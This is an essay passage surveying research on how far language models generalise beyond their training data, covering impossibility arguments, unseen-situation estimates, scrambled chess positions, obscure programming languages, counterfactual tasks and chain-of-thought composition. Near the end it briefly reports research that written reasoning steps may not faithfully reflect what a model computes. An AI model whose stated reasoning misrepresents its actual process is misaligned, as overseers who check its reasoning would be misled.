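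Other impossibility results have a similar gap. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, covers the version of the theorem that deals with search methods. If every problem in a set is equally likely, all methods perform equally well on average only if shuffling any problem's answers among its inputs always gives another problem in the set. Practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) found that a more recent impossibility proof allowed almost arbitrary pairings of situations with human behaviour, although real behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess.

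Wolpert (2020) answers this kind of criticism in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*. He uses the equal weighting as a tool for comparing methods and says that he "in no sense" recommends it as a description of the world. He adds that knowing the real world is not uniform doesn't show which method suits it. By the theorem, a scientist who always picks the method that did worst on held-out data does as well, averaged equally over all possible worlds, as a colleague who picks the method that did best. Preferring the colleague's approach requires some assumption about the world we are in.

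Wolpert is right that logic alone can't justify a learning method. But supporting the open-world argument requires showing that the inductive bias of language models fails in the actual world, and a theorem that treats all biases alike can't show that. The theorem also applies to all unseen cases, including held-out two-digit sums from the training distribution, so it isn't specifically about distribution shift. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker result, that no method working from data alone succeeds in every situation where some other method would. This also applies to people, to the extent that they learn by a fixed method.

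### Counting new situations

If someone draws a sample of coloured balls from an urn, what is the chance that the next ball will be a colour they haven't seen? *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces this problem to work by Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines their estimate as the fraction of the sample whose elements appear exactly once. It gives a way to estimate how much of the world a body of data has missed.

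This is because a ball's colour would be new to someone who had seen only the rest of the sample if and only if that colour appears once in the full sample. So the share of balls whose colour appears only once is how often a ball has a new colour when the rest of the sample is already known.

Suppose a company has logged 10,000 situations its customer-service agent met and sorted them into types. If 600 of the situations are the only ones of their type, the chance that the next situation will be of a new type is about 600/10,000, or 6%. In a task of 50 steps, with a fresh situation at each step, the chance that the agent meets at least one new type is 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95%.

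The 6% estimate is fairly precise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's average squared error is at most 0.6179/n for a sample of n cases. For 10,000 cases, the typical error is at most 0.8 percentage points.

The 95% figure is less secure because it depends on the steps of a task being independent. New situations may come in clusters. For example, one customer's odd problem may make every step new. In the extreme case, where either all the steps of a task are new or none are, only 6% of tasks would contain anything new.

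Both figures also depend on the world staying the same. If a competitor closes and its customers arrive with different problems, the old log can't show how many of their situations will be new. Even without such changes, forecasts of how many new types a longer log would add have a limited range. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that a standard method works well until the sample has doubled but can become unstable after that.

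Now suppose the company describes the same 10,000 situations more coarsely. Its first list had separate types for a refund on a kettle bought with a gift card and a refund on a toaster bought with a gift card. The new list puts both under "refund, gift card". This time only 10 situations are the only ones of their type. The chance that the next situation is new falls to 0.1%, and the chance of meeting a new type in 50 steps falls to 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. (With so few single cases the figure is rough. If there had been 5 or 15 of them, it would have been about 2% or 7%.)

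### New in detail, familiar in structure

Both calculations use the same company agent, customers and log. If the description includes the exact time and wording of every message, all 10,000 situations are unique and the estimate is 100%. If every situation is classed as "a customer wants something", the estimate is zero. So acting in the real world is "always out of distribution" only if situations are described finely enough.

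An example in Landgrebe and Smith's book shows this. To convey how many environments a mind has to deal with, they cite *One Boy's Day*, in which the psychologist Roger Barker and his colleagues took about 450 pages to record what a seven-year-old in Kansas did on 26 April 1949. No other day would match that record. Yet Landgrebe and Smith call it a typical day in the life of a typical schoolboy, which makes sense only at a coarser level of detail, where one school day is much like another. They also hold that reality in general can be viewed at several levels of detail, all consistent with one another.

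The main objection to the open-world argument is that a situation can be new in its details but familiar in its structure, and a system that has learned the structure may handle it without difficulty. The argument depends on using "resemblance" in two senses. The world is full of cases that don't resemble the data in detail, but a system needn't fail on them. For example, a program that adds column by column can handle six-digit sums it has never been given. Failure is likely when a case doesn't resemble the data in structure, but the variety of the world doesn't show that such cases are common.

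A good reply is that what matters is the structure the model has learned, which may not be the one a person would pick out. Shintani's small network failed when each number had an extra zero in front, though the zero makes no difference to anyone who understands addition. A coarse list of types can hide such differences, so a company that trusts the 0.1% figure may be treating some situations as familiar that its agent will get wrong.

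Developers can check which description fits by looking at an agent's results. If the agent fails no more often on types it has encountered once than on common ones, the description is finer than the task needs. If its failures within one type cluster, for example on expired gift cards, the description is too coarse. Experiments that deliberately change the agent's surroundings are a more direct test.

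### From a new situation to a failed task

An agent may still act correctly in a situation that is new in a way that matters. Suppose that 6% of steps are new in this way, that the agent never fails on the others, and that one mistake ruins a 50-step task. If the agent fails on every new step, it fails about 95% of its tasks. If it handles half of the new steps correctly, it fails 78%, and if it handles nine in ten, 26%. A failure rate of 26% would still rule it out for many jobs. So the argument has some force even against a model that generalises well, provided that mistakes are hard to undo.

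Wang and colleagues think a model on its own will always fail on some inputs, however its developers adjust the weights. Some of these inputs need facts that are in neither the weights nor the input, such as yesterday's news or the contents of a private document. Others need exact calculations that a network can't do. They call this limit the parameter coverage ceiling, and they want systems to handle such inputs by looking things up, using tools, splitting problems into parts, checking their own output, and declining to answer or asking a person when necessary.

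The point about facts holds almost by definition. The point about calculation rests heavily on experiments from 2023, and a reasoning model that writes out a long sum digit by digit already splits the problem into parts, as Wang and colleagues recommend. They answer the objection that larger models will solve the problem by saying that scale often helps but can't supply a fact that didn't exist during training. They concede that their remedy can also fail, because a search can return the wrong document and errors can build up over many steps. Their version of the argument is therefore a reason not to rely on a model alone, but it doesn't establish how reliable a model with tools can become.

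### How far people generalise

Landgrebe and Smith contrast machines with the human brain, which they say can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". This description of people is hard to accept. A surgeon who copes with an unexpected bleed has trained for years. A traveller in an unfamiliar foreign railway station has already learned about platforms, tickets and queues, mostly from other people.

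Even famous discoveries may be smaller steps than they look. Darwin and Wallace arrived at natural selection independently, and Newton and Leibniz did the same with calculus. This is easier to explain if most of the necessary ideas were already in circulation. Perhaps people almost never generalise far from what they have learned, but extend it a little at a time. If so, acting competently in the world can't require generalising far, and a machine that relies on situations resembling its training data is in much the same position as a person.

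This idea is hard to test because nobody has a complete record of what any person has learned from. It is also compatible with rare large leaps that matter a great deal. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that people's advantage lies in practical intelligence, which they think works below consciousness and which no training data could convey. But if people owe that ability to evolution and experience, it is a form of preparation, whether or not machines can acquire it.

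A better reply is that small steps add up. People usually keep what they learn, so a problem that was unfamiliar on Monday may be routine by Friday, and they can build on it. A model with fixed weights starts every task from the same place unless its harness supplies notes from earlier ones. On this view, people and models differ in what they retain between tasks. This fits the big world hypothesis, under which agents that keep adapting have an advantage.

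## Tests that keep the rules fixed and make the material unfamiliar

Researchers can test whether a model has learned the rules of a task by comparing its scores on common and rare cases that follow the same rules. A model that has learned the rules should do about equally well on both, while one that relies on having seen similar cases in training will do worse on the rare ones. Researchers can run this test without access to the training data, as long as they have good reason to think that one kind of case is far more common in it than the other.

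Rare cases are often harder for other reasons too, so a drop in the score may have more than one cause.

### Common, near-familiar and scrambled chess positions

Chess suits this design because its rules never change, people have published millions of games, and chess programs stronger than any person can grade each move. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, built three sets of 500 positions:

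- Each common position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players.
- The near-familiar positions came from playing ten random legal moves for each side from the normal start. The team discarded any that were in the database.
- For the scrambled positions, a program put the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares. It rejected boards that the rules don't allow.

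The models received each position as a line of text and had to reply with one move and a short reason for it. The chess engine Stockfish then measured the centipawn loss, which is how much worse the move left the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. The best move loses nothing, and a move that throws away a pawn for no return loses about 100. An illegal move counted as 1,000, the highest possible loss. Pleiss and colleagues also counted illegal moves separately:

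| Model and setting | Common | Near-familiar | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning setting | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest reasoning setting | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

(The GPT-5 rows use a second notation in which the models also had to give their move. In the main notation, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made illegal moves in at least 70% of scrambled positions.)

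Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence that the models generalise badly. A knight moves the same way on every board, and checking whether a move is legal takes a limited number of steps and no strategic judgement. An unfamiliar position should therefore make a player slower, but not more likely to break the rules.

The legal moves also got worse. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's legal moves in common positions lost 26 centipawns on average, about a quarter of what random legal moves lose there. In scrambled positions, its legal moves were no better than random ones.

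### Whether reasoning narrowed the gap

GPT-5 played better when it reasoned for longer. In scrambled positions, moving from minimal to moderate reasoning cut its average loss by 65%, from about 846 centipawns to 299. In common positions, the loss fell by 77%, from about 51 to 12.

Pleiss and colleagues measure generalisation by dividing a model's loss on unfamiliar positions by its loss on familiar ones, so a ratio of 1 would mean that it played equally well on both. GPT-5's ratio was about 17 (846/51) with minimal reasoning and about 25 (299/12) with moderate reasoning. By this measure, more reasoning made GPT-5 generalise worse. Its loss on unfamiliar positions fell sharply, but its loss on familiar ones fell by a larger percentage.

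The ratio is a strange measure of generalisation because it can rise when a model improves only on common positions. If a later model halved its loss on common positions to 6 centipawns and played scrambled positions exactly as GPT-5 did, its ratio would double to about 50.

The ratio also depends on how much a mistake can lose in each kind of position. Pleiss and colleagues ran Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself, on the same positions. It never made an illegal move, but its average loss ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns across the three sets, a factor of about 14. Some of GPT-5's ratio of 16 may therefore reflect the positions rather than a failure to generalise.

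The same problem affects their conclusion about the efficiency of reasoning. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning used about 3,400 tokens on a common position and 17,000 on a scrambled one. Pleiss and colleagues divide the percentage improvement by the number of tokens, which gives 22.5% per thousand tokens for common positions and 3.8% for scrambled ones. They suggest that chains of thought mainly amplify what a model has memorised. But in centipawns, the improvement per thousand tokens was about 12 for common positions and 32 for scrambled ones. Neither calculation establishes where reasoning is more efficient, because GPT-5 could improve by at most 51 centipawns in common positions.

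A model's results on unfamiliar cases are the most useful figure for judging whether it will cope with them. Reasoning improved GPT-5's results on these cases a great deal, but the model still played badly, losing 299 centipawns per move, or roughly the value of a knight or a bishop. The ratio is more useful for judging how much of a model's skill on familiar cases carries over, but only if the familiar and unfamiliar cases are equally hard.

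Pleiss and colleagues also report slow progress on scrambled positions. Between GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, the loss fell by 70% in common positions but only 6% in scrambled ones. But this comparison used GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Raising its reasoning setting reduced the loss in scrambled positions by more than ten times as much as the change of model did.

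### Other explanations for the illegal moves

Besides being less familiar, the scrambled positions more often start with the player to move in check, meaning that the king is under attack and the next move must deal with it. This is the case in 54% of scrambled positions and only 0.4% of common ones. Most moves that look natural are illegal for a player in check, so a model that follows the rules for how each piece moves but fails to account for check would do well on common positions and badly on scrambled ones.

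This explains nearly all of GPT-5's illegal moves with moderate reasoning. It made an illegal move in 21.9% of the scrambled positions that began in check, and in only 0.9% of the others. Overlooking checks is still a failure to generalise, though a much narrower one than losing track of the rules altogether. It resembles the shortcut in Shintani's addition experiment, where a small network learned a rule that worked only on its training sums. The models with little or no reasoning made illegal moves more often in scrambled positions than in near-familiar ones even when there was no check. GPT-4o's rate, for example, rose from 33% to 52%.

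Another problem with the 72.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 is that Pleiss and colleagues limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, which cut off 200 of its 500 answers on scrambled positions. They counted a cut-off answer as illegal if it contained no legal move. They justify this by saying that Claude ignored an instruction to return only the move and a brief reason, and started reasoning in ordinary text instead. That is a fair criticism of how Claude follows instructions, but weak evidence about how well it plays chess. Of the answers that weren't cut off, 54.3% were illegal. Even if every cut-off answer would have reached a legal move, Claude's rate of illegal answers would be about 33%, still far above its 2.2% on common positions.

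The near-familiar positions provide clearer evidence, because only 3.4% of them begin in check and the limit cut off only one of Claude's answers. The rate of illegal moves still rose from 0.2% to 8.2% for Gemini and from 2.2% to 17.0% for Claude. These boards are messier than those from real games, so some of the rise may be because they are harder, but unfamiliarity probably accounts for much of it.

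Nobody has tested people on the same positions. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which novice and expert chess players had to detect checks on a board that used letters instead of the usual symbols. The players slowed down, but their error rate stayed below 1%. This supports the idea that people keep to the rules in unfamiliar conditions, though the task was much simpler than choosing a move. The models also had to work out the board from a line of text, so a fair comparison would give people the same text and perhaps limit their thinking time.

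Another chess experiment comes closer to changing familiarity alone. Rotating a position without pawns by 90 degrees changes how it looks but hardly changes who is winning. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six models evaluate positions before and after changes of this kind. GPT-5.1's average error was about 362 centipawns on standard positions, which is already large, and more than 2,500 on rotated ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Turbo gave much more consistent evaluations, which suggests that not all language models are this sensitive to rotation.

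No one seems to have published a repeat of the scrambled-position test with models from the second half of 2026. The nearest evidence is an unsigned leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, which records how often a model's first attempt at a move is legal in ordinary games. The rate is 99.5% over 61 games for GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, 98.2% over 11 games for Claude Fable 5.2, and 91.9% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. But it is 99.6% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023 that doesn't reason before it answers. We therefore can't infer from a high rate in ordinary games how the newest models would do on scrambled boards.

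### Programming in obscure languages

Programming allows a similar test, because the same problem can be set in a popular language or an obscure one. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, wrote 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing run of values in a list, and set them in five languages invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight single-character commands, which move along a tape of numbers and change them one at a time. Whitespace ignores every character except spaces, tabs and line breaks. A program in Shakespeare reads like the script of a play.

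All five obscure languages can express any program that Python can, but GitHub has about 340 times as many projects in Python as in Brainfuck, and over 60,000 times as many as in Shakespeare. Model developers also have little commercial reason to train on the obscure languages.

Sharma and Chopra gave five models the documentation for each language and counted a problem as solved only if the program passed all six tests. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, the highest score was 11.2% (9 of 80 problems). GPT-5.4 reached it in Befunge-98, whose programs run across a two-dimensional grid, when it could see the results of its attempts and try again up to five times. No model solved any problem above the easiest of the four levels, or any problem in Whitespace. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of only 0.8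 percentage points, which could have been chance. An earlier abstract for *EsoLang-Bench* concluded that in-context learning mainly activates what a model already learned in training and doesn't allow genuine learning.

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) got very different results in a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They gave the same problems to six models working as agents, which could save files, run code any number of times and submit up to three answers to each problem. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages. The team left out the fifth, Unlambda, because its programs ran too slowly. In Whitespace, where no model had solved anything before, three agents solved all 80 problems.

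In the obscure languages Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly, though nobody had told them to. For one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test.

When the team banned the trick, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 79, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27, down from 64. In the first study, GPT-5.4 had solved at most 5 Brainfuck problems. The two studies differ in several details, but together they suggest that part of the improvement came from being able to run and revise code freely, and most of the rest came from writing in a familiar language.

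The results also show that rarity is a poor guide to how hard these languages are. Brainfuck is by far the most common of the four on GitHub, yet five of the six agents did worst in it, or tied for worst. It is laborious for anyone to write, because the programmer has to track every position on the tape. So the fall from 100% to 11% in the first study reflects the languages' awkwardness as well as their unfamiliarity. It also reflects the models' limited chance to experiment, which most programmers would find hard too.

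Sharma and colleagues gave some of the weaker agents written advice to generate the code with another program. The advice barely helped, so the agents' problem was not simply that they lacked the idea. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the Brainfuck problems with or without the advice. It solved 64 when the team supplied a small library of Python tools for generating Brainfuck, with no solutions in it. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7.

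On SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test that uses real bugs from Python projects, the same six agents had scored between 73% and 80%. In the obscure languages, their averages ranged from 11% to 99.7%. The agents performed similarly on familiar work but very differently on unfamiliar work, like the networks that had equal losses on familiar strings but behaved differently on broken ones.

### Counterfactual tasks and altered alphabets

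*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) changed one convention in a familiar task, such as by asking for sums in base nine, and left the rest of the procedure alone. GPT-4 and other models of the time usually did better than chance on these counterfactual tasks, but clearly worse than on the ordinary versions. This suggested that their skill was partly general and partly tied to the usual convention. The drop alone doesn't show that a model lacks the general method, since most people would also make more mistakes in base nine.

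Small models still had this weakness in 2025. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models trained by reinforcement learning on questions whose premises contradicted well-known facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion weights, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. Their chains of thought showed that they used the memorised facts rather than the premises in the questions.

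Another dispute concerned letter-string analogies. If abcd changes to abce, most people say that ijkl should change to ijkm, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 solved such puzzles at least as well as people did. Lewis and Mitchell suspected that it was relying on the ordinary alphabet, which is very common in training text, so in 2024 they repeated the test with shuffled alphabets and made-up sequences of symbols. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) recounts that the 136 people tested did significantly better than GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that the models did much worse once the alphabet changed.

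Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet also tests counting. To find the letter two places after another in an unfamiliar list, a solver has to keep track of positions, which the models of the time did badly. They reported that GPT-4 solved the shuffled puzzles about as well as people when it could write and run code. This was a reasonable defence of GPT-4's ability to see the analogy, but without code it still did not reliably give the right answer.

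Newer models have made the dispute largely out of date. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five models on 1,200 puzzles each in a scrambled alphabet. GPT-5.4, at a high reasoning setting, got 99.2% right in one version and 97.3% in another with a different interval between letters. Its accuracy depended on how much reasoning it did, and several of the models had trouble with puzzles that involved correcting a faulty sequence. The type of puzzle may no longer have been new to the models, since shuffled alphabets had been in the research literature for two years, but the 2024 results are still no longer a guide to what language models can do.

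### Easy questions with small changes

The newest models still sometimes answer the familiar version of a question when given a different one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found this in 8% of the wrong answers that 18 models gave to simple questions. For instance, a model might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after someone has changed the detail it depends on.

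Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested how reliably models do things that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule for rearranging letters. The test has 136 groups of four questions. Each group contains an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill. Each model answered every question six times, without tools. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would get a question right on a single try, and how often it would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a group four times.

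The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but met the stricter standard for only 86% of groups on average. GPT-6.2 Astra met it most often, for 92.4% of groups. Claude Fable 5.2 got 93.4% right on a single try and met the stricter standard for 73.7% of groups. The five best models each answered at least one question correctly in every group, so they rarely lacked a skill altogether.

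Some of this fall is arithmetic. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, it would get all 16 right only 0.978^16, or 70%, of the time. It did much better than that because it got most questions right every time and a few wrong every time.

The mistakes clustered on particular questions more than on particular skills. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. It drew 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three questions together drew only 11. A change that looks trivial to a person can evidently affect many models at once, though this variant may also be harder for people, because Kelly and colleagues tested people only on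 the original questions.

This isn't strictly a test of out-of-distribution generalisation, since nobody measured how far the questions were from the training data. The scores also understate how reliable the models are on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions and variants that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong.

Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from low to high increased its score on the stricter standard from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on questions about reading images. Misreading an image caused 73% of all wrong answers, so poor image reading, rather than misapplied rules, explains much of the remaining unreliability on this test.

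People make mistakes on these questions too. With pen and paper, they got 91% of the original questions right, even though the team had removed every question that fewer than three of four people could solve. The best models scored higher on a single try. Nobody asked the same person to answer four versions of a question four times each, so we can't conclude from the 86% that the models are less consistent than people.

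## How a model with fixed weights can handle something new

A model's weights stay the same while it answers, but it can still succeed on cases unlike its training data. It may have learned a general rule in training, or it may pick up a new task from examples in the prompt. It can also work through a problem in a chain of thought, or use a program for part of the work. Some researchers also let the weights change during use. A shortcut learned in training, by contrast, gives right answers only while new cases resemble the old ones.

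### A taxi model that a single wrong turn could ruin

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether small transformers trained only on driving directions relied on shortcuts. Each training example gave a starting point and a destination in Manhattan, followed by the turns of a route between them. The models never received a map. One model, with about 89 million weights, was trained on 2.9 million shortest routes. For pairs of places that weren't in its training data, it gave the shortest route 97% of the time.

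The team then forced detours by randomly replacing 1% of the model's turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10% of turns, it fell to 6%. Routes in the training data averaged just under 40 turns, so a 1% chance per turn puts at least one detour into about a third of them. Although the street map hadn't changed, one unexpected turn was therefore usually enough to ruin a route.

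Another of the models was trained on random routes through the city and was much more robust. Even when the team replaced half of its turns, 93% of its routes were valid. It was much larger than the first model and had about 40 times as much training text, but this probably isn't the main reason, because a third model that was just as large and trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes was as fragile as the first. The random routes included places and sequences of turns that no efficient driver would choose.

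Vafa and colleagues thought that even the random-walk model was far from recovering the street map. The map they reconstructed from its routes contained impossible streets and flyovers. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's internal activity whether the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. In the shortest-path model, they could do this for only 12.7%. When they edited the random-walk model's internal representation of the taxi's position, it usually chose its next turn as if the taxi had moved, which shows that it was using its map.

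The model failed because it sometimes lost track of its location on the map. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping form and confuses them when the signal for the current one is weak. This happened mostly late in long rides that were still far from their destination, a situation that made up only 0.1% of training positions. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. So a model can learn the right structure and still fail out of distribution by applying it in the wrong place.

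In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) propose training a transformer to also predict its own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues compared two random-walk models of the same size and found that this change raised the share of street connections they could read from the network from 82% to 95%, but raised the success rate on detours only from 77.5% to 78.5%. The choice of training routes made a far larger difference.

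These models are small, date from 2024, and learned from one kind of data, so their failures are weak evidence about what current language models can do. They still clearly show that near-perfect scores on familiar cases can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut.

### Learning a rule from varied data

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested directly whether variety in the training data leads a model to a rule. Their transformers, with about 90 million weights, received five tokens and had to supply a sixth. The first three tokens followed an ABA or an ABB pattern, and the next two began a second group that the model had to complete in the same way. After "fox cup fox, owl pen", for example, the answer is "owl". After "fox cup cup, owl pen", it is "pen". (The real tokens were arbitrary symbols.)

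In the most extreme version, half of the vocabulary appeared only in the A role during training and the other half only in the B role. If animals are always A and objects always B, a model can get every training case right without using the pattern, by repeating the fourth word when the third is an animal and the fifth word otherwise. Li and Webb then swapped the roles. After "cup fox cup, pen owl", this shortcut gives "owl", while the pattern gives "pen".

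Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed this reversed test, but models with much larger vocabularies passed it, even though the roles had been just as predictable in their training. This is presumably because a model with 10,000 tokens would have to learn 10,000 separate associations to use the shortcut, while one rule covers them all.

To check what the networks had learned, Li and Webb replaced the internal signal for one pattern with the signal for another and counted how often the answer changed to match. With 100 tokens in random roles, the answer changed 5% of the time when there were only two patterns to learn and 95% of the time when there were ten, so a greater variety of rules could make up for a small vocabulary. Models with small vocabularies also learned the rule when trained for much longer. A simpler network without attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate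 tokens to one another, learned the rule too, so the data seem to have mattered more than the design.

The reversed test shows only that a learned rule can carry over to new material. The models had trained on up to five million prompts that used the two patterns, and the test used the same patterns with the tokens in unfamiliar roles. A model needs another source for a rule that was missing from its training.

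### Learning from examples in the prompt

The prompt is one place where a model with fixed weights can get information about a new task. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked out which unfamiliar rules a model can learn from examples in its prompt, in a simple mathematical setting. Each prompt pairs inputs with outputs from one hidden formula, and the model must predict the output for a final input.

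Suppose a model predicts the total bill from the quantities of fruit bought, and each prompt contains receipts based on its own set of prices. In training, only apples ever cost anything. If the model then gets a prompt in which pears cost as much as apples, it will treat the pears as free, however many receipts the prompt contains, because it learned in training to extract only the price of apples. If the quantities of the two fruits vary equally, it will miss half of the variation in the bills.

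Now suppose that half of the training prompts include charges only for apples and the other half only for pears. No training prompt includes charges for both, yet the model can work out both prices from a new prompt that does.

Kwon and colleagues prove a general version of this. The possible price lists in training form a subspace with r dimensions, which means that they can vary in r independent ways. If the new price lists lie at an angle θ to that subspace, then the model's average squared error approaches

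r sin²θ + σ²

as the prompts get longer, where σ² is random noise that no model could predict. In the apple example, r is 1 and θ is 45°, so sin²θ is one half. At 90°, the model does no better than if it always answered zero.

If the training tasks come from several subspaces, the error shrinks to the noise level for any task in their span, meaning any combination of the directions in the training tasks, provided the prompt is fairly long. With two five-dimensional subspaces and no noise, the prompt needs about 100 examples for the theorem to guarantee an error below a tenth of what always answering zero would give. The proof covers a very simplified transformer, but a small GPT-2 model behaved the same way, including on combinations of cosine curves.

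A model cannot adapt along a direction that is missing from all of its training tasks. For example, a model trained only on apples and pears will still treat bananas as free.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that large language models do well on unfamiliar tasks because their varied training text has a wide span. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can list the independent directions in text from a large part of the internet.

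With ordinary language, models often rely on how closely a question resembles one of the examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tried to get models to state a general rule from the examples before they received the question. Simply asking for a rule lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test problems, from 53% to 38% for a model with 4 billion weights and from 74% to 62% for GPT-5. The team then trained the small model by rewarding it for rules that led to correct answers, and its accuracy rose to 63%. Models thus seem able to improve, with training, at finding a useful rule in a handful of examples.

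### Combining familiar steps in a chain of thought

A chain of thought lets a model attempt a new problem as a series of familiar steps. Zhao, Tan and colleagues argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) that this works only close to the training distribution, and call it "a brittle mirage" beyond that.

In one experiment, models were trained from scratch on letter puzzles with two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each puzzle applies two operations in a row, and the model writes out the intermediate result before its answer.

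The two operations can be combined in four ways. The models solved every puzzle when they had practised the combination. When they had practised only the other three, they got 0.01% right, even though those three included both operations. Their written steps were correct every time, but their final answers were almost always wrong. In another test, which reversed the order of the two operations, the answers were always right even though the steps were always wrong. The order doesn't affect the result, so a model could follow the order it had practised and still reach the right answer.

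Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four.

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke objects that we can't learn anything about reasoning models from a model with only about 600,000 weights. This objection is somewhat weaker now that Zhao and colleagues report similar patterns in models of up to 3 billion weights, and in existing models of 8 and 14 billion weights that they trained further on the puzzles.

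Goedecke also objects that the puzzles require only computation. A reasoning model often abandons one approach and tries another, but these puzzles have a fixed procedure that leaves no alternatives to try. This is a fair point, and it means the results don't cover problems where a model can find and correct its own mistakes. He adds that people also reason badly outside their own fields, and that the paper doesn't compare the models with people. That is a good reason to avoid the word "mirage", but it doesn't make the models more reliable.

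I'd put more weight on a different problem.

The main experiments have very little variety. They use only four combinations, so a model can easily get a perfect training score by memorising three of them, just as a model with 100 tokens could by memorising roles. The models also learned by imitating worked solutions, whereas developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning gives better results on new combinations than imitation alone. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models only on chains of three operations and tested them on new chains of two to eight. Models that had only imitated solutions failed quickly as the chains got longer, and reinforcement learning raised accuracy by about 40 percentage points on average. Models that practised whole chains in reinforcement learning reached 42.6% on unfamiliar chains, compared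 with 14.8% for models that practised single operations.

Two other experiments suggest the same. In *Composition-RL* (2026), practice on two-part problems raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion weights on three-part problems from 46% to 74%. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, and to find solutions with an unfamiliar structure, but they remained weak at solutions nested to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)).

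Other results are less encouraging. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models could often do well on each of two mathematical skills and still fail on problems that needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model progress from chains of two problems to chains of three to five, but only if its earlier training had included some two-problem chains. Without them, the model didn't improve, even though it had all the individual skills. The paper notes that this is in tension with work by Yuan and colleagues, where reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had. On balance, a chain of thought can help a model solve new combinations of steps, but combining steps seems to be a separate skill that some models lack.

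The written steps may also be an unfaithful record of what the network does, according to a growing body of research described in Quanta Magazine (2026). This is a problem for anyone who wants to check a model's reasoning by reading the steps, but they can still improve the answers, as they did for GPT-5 on scrambled chessboards.

### Handing the calculation to a program

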